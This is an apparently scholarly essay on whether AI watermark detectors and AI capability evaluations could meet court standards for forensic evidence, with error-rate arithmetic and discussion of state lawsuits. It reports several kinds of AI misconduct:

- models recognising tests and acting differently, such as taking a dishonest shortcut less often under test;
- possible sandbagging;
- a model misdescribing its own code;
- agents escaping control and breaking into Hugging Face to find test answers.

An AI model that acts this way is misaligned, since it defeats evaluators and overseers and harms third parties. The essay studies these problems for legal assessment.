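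Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested the watermarking methods KGW, Unigram, and SynthID-Text against the Daubert factors. Unigram uses a single green list throughout a text. SynthID-Text, which Google developed and uses, scores words differently and can return "uncertain." They tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not Google's own system. For each method, they used 15 prompts to generate 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens each. A small AI model then paraphrased each text up to 15 times, and they kept the versions that preserved the meaning but changed enough of the wording. They also ran the detectors on paraphrased human writing.

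| Method | Watermarked texts detected before editing | Paraphrases of those detected texts still detected | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 1 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The detectors missed most of the watermarks even in unedited text, and paraphrasing removed nearly all of the rest. The 100 paraphrases in the KGW row all came from the nine texts the detector had caught, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate texts would be. The short texts also made detection difficult.

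Tamim and Khan imagine a prosecutor who offers a positive result and a defense lawyer who paraphrases the text until the watermark disappears. They write that the prosecution's evidence "just evaporated," but the original text still has the watermark. The strength of a positive result depends on how often the detector flags human writing. KGW made no such mistakes on 237 texts, which puts the upper bound on that rate at about 1.3 percent. With a sensitivity of 30 percent, a positive result would multiply the odds of a watermark by at least 20 or so. The true bound is probably higher because some of the 237 texts were likely paraphrases of the same originals, and someone could also forge a watermark. Even so, Tamim and Khan's conclusion that KGW fails the error-rate factor seems too sweeping for a positive result on unedited text. A negative result is almost no evidence that a person wrote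 the text.

The open-source SynthID detector did much worse. It flagged 5.4 percent of the human texts, including a standard typing-test sentence, and the upper bound on that rate is about 9 percent. The study's counts imply that it flagged at most 14 of the 236 paraphrased watermarked texts, or 6 percent, so it was hardly more likely to flag those than human texts.

Detection rates also varied sharply with test conditions. Tamim and Khan cite a larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that tested ten watermarking methods on three AI models.

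| Method and conditions | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, unedited (Liang and colleagues) | 99.8 percent |
| SynthID-Text, unedited, 50 tokens (Tamim and Khan) | 20 percent |
| SynthID-Text, moderately paraphrased (Liang and colleagues) | 49.8 percent |
| SynthID-Text, translated (Liang and colleagues) | 23.2 percent |
| KGW, text from the OPT model, after an attack (Liang and colleagues) | 85.8 percent |
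| KGW, text from the LLaMA3 model, after the same attack (Liang and colleagues) | 33.4 percent |

Each figure was measured under particular conditions, and none is the error rate of watermark detection in general. A witness who quoted 99.8 percent for a short, edited message would be citing an accurate figure that was measured under different conditions. Error rates also depend on the detector's threshold. When Tamim and Khan moved the SynthID threshold by 10 percent, 93.6 percent of the detector's verdicts changed, partly because its scores fell in such a narrow range that the shift covered most of it. Still, an error rate measured at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at another, and a party who could choose the threshold after seeing the disputed text could often choose the verdict.

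Researchers can deal with some of this by fixing the threshold in advance and measuring errors separately for each AI model and text length. Editing is a harder problem because a disputed text may contain no sign of whether someone paraphrased it, so a court may be unable to tell which measured error rate applies. A DNA analyst, by comparison, can at least estimate whether a sample falls within the tested range.

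## What the error rate of an AI capability evaluation would be

A capability evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks, often to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a law or a company's policy requires some action. If a court treated the evaluation as a method, like fingerprint comparison, its result would be that the model is above or below the threshold, and its error rate would be how often that result is wrong. Researchers rarely have a list of right answers to check these results against, as they do when they test a watermark detector and know which texts carry a watermark because they put it there.

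Companies already make decisions of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the tests the company ran before release. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which put it above one threshold. It also judged, "with some uncertainty," that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which put it below the next threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model between the same two thresholds, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher one. The company weighed many observations and reached a judgment, as a firearms examiner does, and nobody has measured how often such judgments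 are wrong.

### False positives and false negatives

A capability evaluation gives a false positive when it puts a model above the threshold but the model cannot do the real task the threshold is meant to represent. This usually happens because a high test score does not carry over to the real task. For example, a model may answer written questions about laboratory methods better than experts but be little help to a beginner working in a lab.

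A false negative occurs when a model has a capability but scores below the threshold for it. One possible cause is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to find the prompts, tools or extra training that would bring out the model's best performance. The model may also underperform, for example because it responds differently to inputs that look like a test.

In a criminal trial, a false positive is usually the worse error. In an AI capability evaluation, a false positive mostly harms the company, which restricts its model unnecessarily, while a false negative can put the public at risk. A company that tests its own model therefore has a commercial reason to prefer false negatives.

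A model that solves a task on a test has shown that it can do the task, unless it found the answer somewhere or exploited the grading, whereas a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt. But success is weaker evidence of what the model can do outside the test, so a conclusion drawn from either result can be wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Testers choose a few dozen or a few hundred tasks from a much larger body of work, so the score depends on which tasks they choose. They tend to choose tasks that a computer can grade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks, mostly in software, that are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and acknowledges that models do worse on messier ones. For forensic software, Abebe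 and colleagues propose letting the opposing side choose both the performance measure and the test inputs. That would suit capability evaluations too, since both choices can decide the result.

The same model can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add less information than runs on new tasks would. METR reports that, among tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and solved the rest on only some runs. If it solved those remaining tasks half the time, six runs of one task would give only about as much information as 1.4 runs of separate tasks.

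Grading also introduces errors. METR uses software and people to look for runs in which a model passed by exploiting the scoring, and several reviewers then check the suspicious runs. Exploits can be hard to tell from legitimate solutions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which automated graders accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The accusation at first seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code. Broken tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. If 2 tasks in 100 are impossible to pass, a perfect model scores 98 percent, so no model can pass a 99 percent threshold.

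Leaked answers inflate scores. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic improved its checks and found three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. The score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a version that used several agents at once, the checks found 11 of these problems. When Anthropic reran those 11 without the leaks, the model still solved eight. The effect on the score was small because the test is large. On a test of 40 tasks, three leaked answers could add up to 7.5 percentage points.

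The largest source of error is probably the inference from test results to harm. A threshold for biological weapons is about what people could do with the model's help, but they would also need materials, manual skill and time, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

### Twenty-six tasks out of forty

Suppose a company must add safeguards if a model can solve more than 50 percent of some class of tasks. Testers give the model 40 of these tasks, and it solves 26, or 65 percent. To declare the model above the threshold, they need a lower confidence bound above 50 percent, the counterpart to the upper bound that PCAST recommended for false positives. The lower bound is the true success rate at which the model would solve 26 or more only 5 percent of the time. Here it is about 51 percent, just high enough to declare the model above the threshold.

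This calculation assumes that the 40 results are independent. Test designers often write tasks in families, for example five tasks about the same database, and a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others. Suppose the 40 tasks form 8 families of 5, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family. The effective sample size is

40 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) = 40 / 2.2 ≈ 18

With 18 tasks, a score of 65 percent is about 12 correct answers, and the lower bound falls to about 43 percent. The same 26 correct answers are no longer enough to conclude that the model is above the threshold.

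| | Independent tasks | 8 families of 5, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks | 40 | 18 |
| Lower 95 percent bound for a score of 26 | 51 percent | 43 percent |
| Score needed to declare the model above 50 percent | 26 or more | 29 or more |
| Score needed to declare it below 50 percent | 14 or fewer | 11 or fewer |

Scores between the last two rows support neither answer. That range is 15 to 25 if the tasks are independent and 12 to 28 if they come in families. Firearms examiners can at least report a comparison as inconclusive. If a model scores 24 out of 40 and the company announces that it "did not cross the threshold", the company has reported an inconclusive result as an exclusion.

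In the example, if the model's true success rate were 50 percent, independent tasks would produce a score of 26 or more about 4 percent of the time. With the task families, this would happen roughly 12 percent of the time, so a rule that seems to keep the false positive rate under 5 percent would have a rate more than twice as high. False negatives would be far more common, since a model with a true success rate of 65 percent would score below 26 more than 40 percent of the time, even if the tasks were independent.

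Testers who ran each task six times and treated the 240 runs as independent would calculate a lower bound of about 60 percent, but they would still have only 8 families of tasks. They would need more families to solve the problem.

METR's tasks have this structure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families among the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until May 2026. They write that the assumption of independence is "certainly wrong," although the estimates based on it may still be sound. METR reduces the problem by giving large families less weight.

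These figures describe only the error from sampling tasks. They do not account for the possibility that the testers used a poor prompt, or that success on the tasks had nothing to do with the harm in question.

### The missing answer key

In the firearms studies, researchers knew which gun had fired each bullet because they had fired the bullets themselves. A capability evaluation can usually check each task against a known answer, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly, but it can't check its final verdict this way because nobody knows independently whether the model has the dangerous ability. Three things could partly make up for the lack of a known answer.

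The closest equivalent to a bullet from a known gun would be a model with a planted ability. Researchers could train some models to show a skill only after a certain password, leave other models without the skill, and ask evaluators to work out which models have it. The share of planted abilities that the evaluators missed would measure their false negative rate. By PCAST's arithmetic, they would have to find the skill in all 59 of 59 models to show that the rate was below 5 percent. Researchers could afford to train 59 small models, but not 59 as large as the best commercial ones. A planted skill may also be easier or harder to draw out than one a model acquired in ordinary training. For both reasons, a court could see the same gap between the data and the opinion that the Supreme Court described in *Joiner*.

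Later events are a poor guide to whether a verdict about dangerous abilities was right. If a company restricts a model and no harm follows, the restrictions may have worked or the model may have been harmless anyway. If the company releases a model as safe and no harm follows, perhaps nobody tried to misuse it. The *Mitchell* court made a similar mistake when it took the small number of known fingerprint errors as a sign that the error rate was low.

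Performance on ordinary work is a better check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with the lengths models could handle in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times the real ones. Those ratios combine extrapolation errors with differences between tests and work, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size.

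The third substitute is a controlled trial in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that compared two models in this way. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A trial like this measures what people can do with a model, which is much closer to what most thresholds concern.

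### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

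The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

This null result excludes less than it seems to. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a beginner's chances by three quarters or raised them from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial rules out a tripling but not a doubling, which is roughly the effect Hong and colleagues designed it to detect (an increase from 18.8 to 40.4 percent). It yielded little information because far fewer people succeeded in either group than the researchers had expected. They calculate that it had a 73 percent chance of detecting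 a tripling of the odds of success and a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling. In the terms used for forensic methods, that 36 percent is the trial's sensitivity to a doubling of the odds, which it would have missed almost two times in three.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, although it uses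 more of the data.

Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests in 2025. The trial suggests that it would have been a false positive to conclude from those tests that AI could greatly help a novice in the laboratory. But the participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be true.

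The models are also out of date. The newest arrived in the last weeks of the trial. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced models.

### The trial against PCAST's six conditions

PCAST wrote its conditions for studies of forensic examiners, but they can be applied to this trial with little change.

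| PCAST's condition | What Hong and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enough participants and samples, similar to real cases | 153 people at one site; too few successes; simplified tasks with materials supplied | Partly met |
| Nobody involved knows the right answers | People scoring the samples did not know who had used AI; participants had to know | Mostly met |
| Design and analysis fixed in advance | Registered the main measure before the trial and the analysis plan before seeing who was in which group; made some changes along the way | Mostly met |
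| No stake in the outcome | Independent researchers, but an AI industry body was among the funders | Partly met |
| Open data, software and results | Published the analysis plan and the code | Mostly met |
| Several separate groups with similar results | Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller or shorter | Not met |

After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did so before learning which samples came from the AI group, so they could not have chosen the change to favor one answer. The change seems consistent with the purpose of PCAST's rule, which is to stop researchers from adjusting a study to suit its results, though a critic could say that a strict reading of the rule forbids it.

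The trial was not entirely independent of the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, helped pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board, and staff of several AI companies helped with the design. The funders had no authority over the trial, so they had a smaller role than DNA software developers have in their own validation studies.

Few capability evaluations would do as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but other scientists cannot check them against the redacted evidence, and PCAST's fifth condition requires that they be able to.

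Even if the trial earned full marks, it would not establish an error rate. PCAST wanted to know how often a method errs across many cases, and the trial is one measurement of one generation of models. To find how often a method wrongly places models above or below a threshold, researchers would have to apply it to many models whose true abilities they knew.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, shows how uncertain a single result can be even when researchers take great care. For each task, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes an average of their successful times. It then fits a curve for each model that predicts the probability of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

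log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not the time the model takes. METR chooses its prompts and tools using a separate set of tasks to avoid tailoring the model to the test.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This result would have been inconclusive under a law that set a threshold of 24 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, which left few very long ones to distinguish it from a stronger model, and because METR had often estimated how long those took people instead of measuring it. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of tasks had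 expert estimates in place of measured times. By May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The interval does not include every source of error. METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which could move a 12-hour estimate to about 5 hours or about 28.

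The rate of progress was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. An error that affects all models alike changes every estimate but not the ratios between them. A threshold that compares a new model with an older one would therefore be easier to apply reliably than one set in hours. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model could go from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

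METR added longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold in a year, so an error rate measured on one year's models might not apply to the next year's.

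The new tasks also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluation with only checkable tasks could place a model above a threshold for automated research even though the model lacked abilities that research requires.

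### Models that recognize tests

Firearms examiners in Houston who realized they were handling a test answered "inconclusive" more often. Models can also recognize tests. According to Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. It found signs that Claude had identified a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Researchers cannot check these readings independently, because they can observe what a model has registered only through tools of this kind. The readings do become rarer when researchers make a test more realistic, as one would expect.

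*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior. In 43 percent of these audits, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, internal readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. The audits look for misconduct, so they do not show that the model performed worse on tests of ability. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published how often the model recognized a test but said little about how much that changed what it did.

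In an experiment described in a post by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 took a dishonest shortcut available in its environment in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The writer calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, but it shows that a rate measured in an obvious test can be several times too low for ordinary use.

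For tests of ability, the effect could make results more or less accurate. A model that takes fewer shortcuts in an obvious test might get a lower but more accurate score, while a model that held back in a test of dangerous skills would produce a false negative. Models may also try to find out how they will be graded. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators would score them.

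Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is also difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Which model had produced the real transcripts accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the results and could change the ranking of the models. Prompts that worked well for detecting this recognition in one model did little better than chance on others. Figures from different companies are therefore comparable only if the companies used the same method.

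In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for one set of behavioral tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often said that it was being tested, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Anthropic has since tried suppressing a model's internal signs of recognizing a test and then repeating its tests, including one of biology knowledge. Suppression is more useful for estimating an error rate. A crime laboratory cannot make an examiner forget that a case is a test, but an AI evaluator can run the same model on the same tasks hundreds of times, with and without suppression, and report both scores.

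## An AI capability evaluation in a lawsuit or enforcement action

Early court disputes over capability evaluations will probably arise under state law. Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, but three large states have. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. State officials enforce these laws and would usually sue in state court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for that purpose, so a company would need another legal ground to move the case to federal court.

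California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

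Most of these are duties to publish and report, so an official can often prove a violation from dates and a few documents. The official needs an evaluation when claiming that a company's statement about its model's abilities was false.

### General acceptance in three states

California has two tests for expert evidence, and *People v. Kelly* (1976), another case about voice spectrograms, adopted the Frye test for new scientific techniques. The side offering the technique must show that specialists generally accept it, that the witness is qualified, and that the witness followed correct procedures in the case. The prosecution's only witness on general acceptance was Ernest Nash, a Michigan police officer who specialized in voice identification. California's highest court reversed the conviction, partly because Nash had built a career on the technique and might not describe opposing views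 fairly. An AI company's head of evaluations would face the same objection as a witness on general acceptance.

The other test, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), covers expert opinion more broadly. A small dental-implant company sued over a failed clinical trial, and its expert testified that the company would otherwise have become a world leader, putting its lost profits at possibly more than a billion dollars. The court held that judges must exclude speculative opinions, borrowing the term "analytical gap" from *Joiner*. An expert who went straight from a model's evaluation score to a forecast of mass casualties would have trouble meeting *Sargon* even if every specialist accepted the evaluation.

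New York's courts apply the Frye test in civil as well as criminal cases. In *People v. Williams* (2020), the state's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on FST, the New York City laboratory's DNA program. The court wanted support from people with no professional interest in FST, because the laboratory's own confidence in the program did not amount to general acceptance. Illinois's rules of evidence include the Frye test but apply it only to "new or novel" scientific methods.

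Because these courts do not treat error rate as a separate factor, an opponent would have to call specialists to testify that the field does not accept an evaluation whose errors nobody has measured. Such specialists would be easy to find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether stronger models might resist human control. Companies report scores on various tests of this, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Coming from a METR researcher, this statement would damage the case for admitting such an evaluation, though Cotra was writing in a personal capacity.

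Cotra's criticism concerns evaluations of what models might try to do. Tests of what they can do, such as whether they can fix a bug or find a security flaw, are more settled, so a judge could accept one kind of evaluation and reject the other. The ruling may also depend on whom the judge counts as part of the field. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit counted only forensic DNA specialists. A judge who counted only people who run AI evaluations would probably find more agreement than one who also counted statisticians.

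A party could try to avoid the Frye test by arguing that setting a test and counting the right answers is not new. This is a fair description of scoring 40 programming tasks, but it doesn't cover the step from the score to a claim about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Hearings before federal agencies

The rules of evidence are much looser when a federal agency holds its own hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive "any oral or documentary evidence" and tells them to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or repetitive. An agency must still base its decision on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence." The reliability of an evaluation therefore matters mostly at the end of the case, when the agency, and later a court, asks whether the whole record supports the decision.

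Agency hearings can accept expert testimony even when the expert withholds some of the underlying data. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert at a disability benefits hearing estimated how many jobs Michael Biestek could still do, relying partly on private employer surveys that the expert refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. An agency might similarly rely on an evaluator who cannot reveal a company's confidential data. But agencies that want fines may have to go to federal court, where Rule 702 applies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties.

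### Ability, knowledge and admission

Lawyers can offer the same evaluation for three purposes, and its error rate matters in different ways.

| Purpose | What the evaluation has to show | Role of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| To prove what a model can do | That its result is right | Central |
| To prove what a developer knew or failed to report | That the developer had the result | Secondary |
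| To use the developer's own statement against it | That the developer made or adopted the statement | Affects weight only |

To prove what a model can do, a party needs an expert who can defend the evaluation result, and the opposing party can raise every error described in the previous section. In federal court, draft Rule 707 would raise similar questions if no expert testified.

A plaintiff may be able to prove knowledge by showing only that somebody ran the test and told the company the result. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, partly takes this approach. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier alleges that the company ignored and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. A warning can prove that a company had notice of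 a problem even if it later turns out to be exaggerated. Error rates may still matter to the defense, however, because a company could argue that it reasonably ignored a test known to give many false alarms.

A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 illustrates how a case about disclosure might work, although the case would not be strong. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

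The case would depend on comparing the two versions, and the judge would not need to know the true figure. Anthropic could reasonably argue that it spoke in good faith because its public statement matched its best estimate, although the statement left out the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

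A company's own statements are the easiest evidence to admit against it, because the hearsay rule does not exclude an opponent's statements, even opinions or claims made without firsthand knowledge. Four nonprofits rely heavily on such statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

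Amodei's 25 percent is a personal guess, and nobody knows how often such guesses are wrong, but the plaintiffs can probably put it before the court because he runs a company they are suing. A careful evaluation by outside scientists, with its uncertainty stated, would have to pass *Kelly* and *Sargon*. Admitting a company's own statements is fair, because the company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, but this does not make the guess more accurate. A judge can still exclude a statement that would mislead more than it would help.

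The rule also covers a company's statements only when they are offered against it. Anthropic could not offer its own system card to prove that a model was safe without satisfying the hearsay rule, and it would probably need an expert as well. An outside evaluator's report is not the company's statement unless the company adopts it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote to a House of Commons committee about METR's finding that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), states, "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions." A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic adopted METR's conclusions with this sentence.

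### Workado and Pieces Technologies

In two actions against sellers of AI products, regulators challenged accuracy claims made in advertising. Both companies settled, so no judge decided whether the test results were admissible.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the Commission alleged it had trained the tool to classify only academic writing. The Commission's order bars Workado from making claims about how well its products work unless the claims are not misleading and the company has reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

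The 98 percent figure may well have been accurate for academic writing, but there was a gap between the text in the test and the text customers would submit. *Joiner* raises the same problem for expert witnesses. "Accuracy" also combines the two kinds of error. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know how often the tool flags human writing, which can't be determined from either the 98 or the 53 percent figure.

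Unlike a party in an ordinary lawsuit, the Commission could win without establishing the true error rate of Workado's tool. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the Commission could win by showing that Workado's support was inadequate. A law requiring AI companies to have evidence for their safety claims would work the same way.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something dangerous. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent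 auditor check them.

By PCAST's arithmetic, the company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to put the upper bound below 1 in 100,000. Qualified reviewers would have to compare each summary with the patient's record without missing an error. Such a study is possible, but a rate based on a few thousand summaries could not support the advertisement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

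On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

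The agents came from experimental versions of OpenAI's models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them when experimenting. He calls the attack entirely foreseeable and claims that the company promised strict control over these tests, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

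Bonta has sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, so the order matters much more than the fine unless the court counts violations differently.

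OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports.

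Much of the case would not need a capability evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which is better proof than any test that they could. To show how many agents took part and what each did, the state would need someone to interpret the logs. If investigators used an AI model to sort the logs, the model's error rate would become an issue.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends mainly on the company's documents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That difference does not by itself prove concealment. The court would have to learn what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, when it discovered each incident and what it had promised to disclose. Documents would also help show whether the company could foresee the attack, because any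 earlier evaluation in which its models escaped or attacked systems would be evidence that it knew they could do so.

The request for an order is harder to support without experts. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. To show that the danger continues, Bonta would probably need an expert to testify about what the company's current models can do and whether the new safeguards would contain them. The July models would be weak evidence of a continuing danger by the time of a trial.

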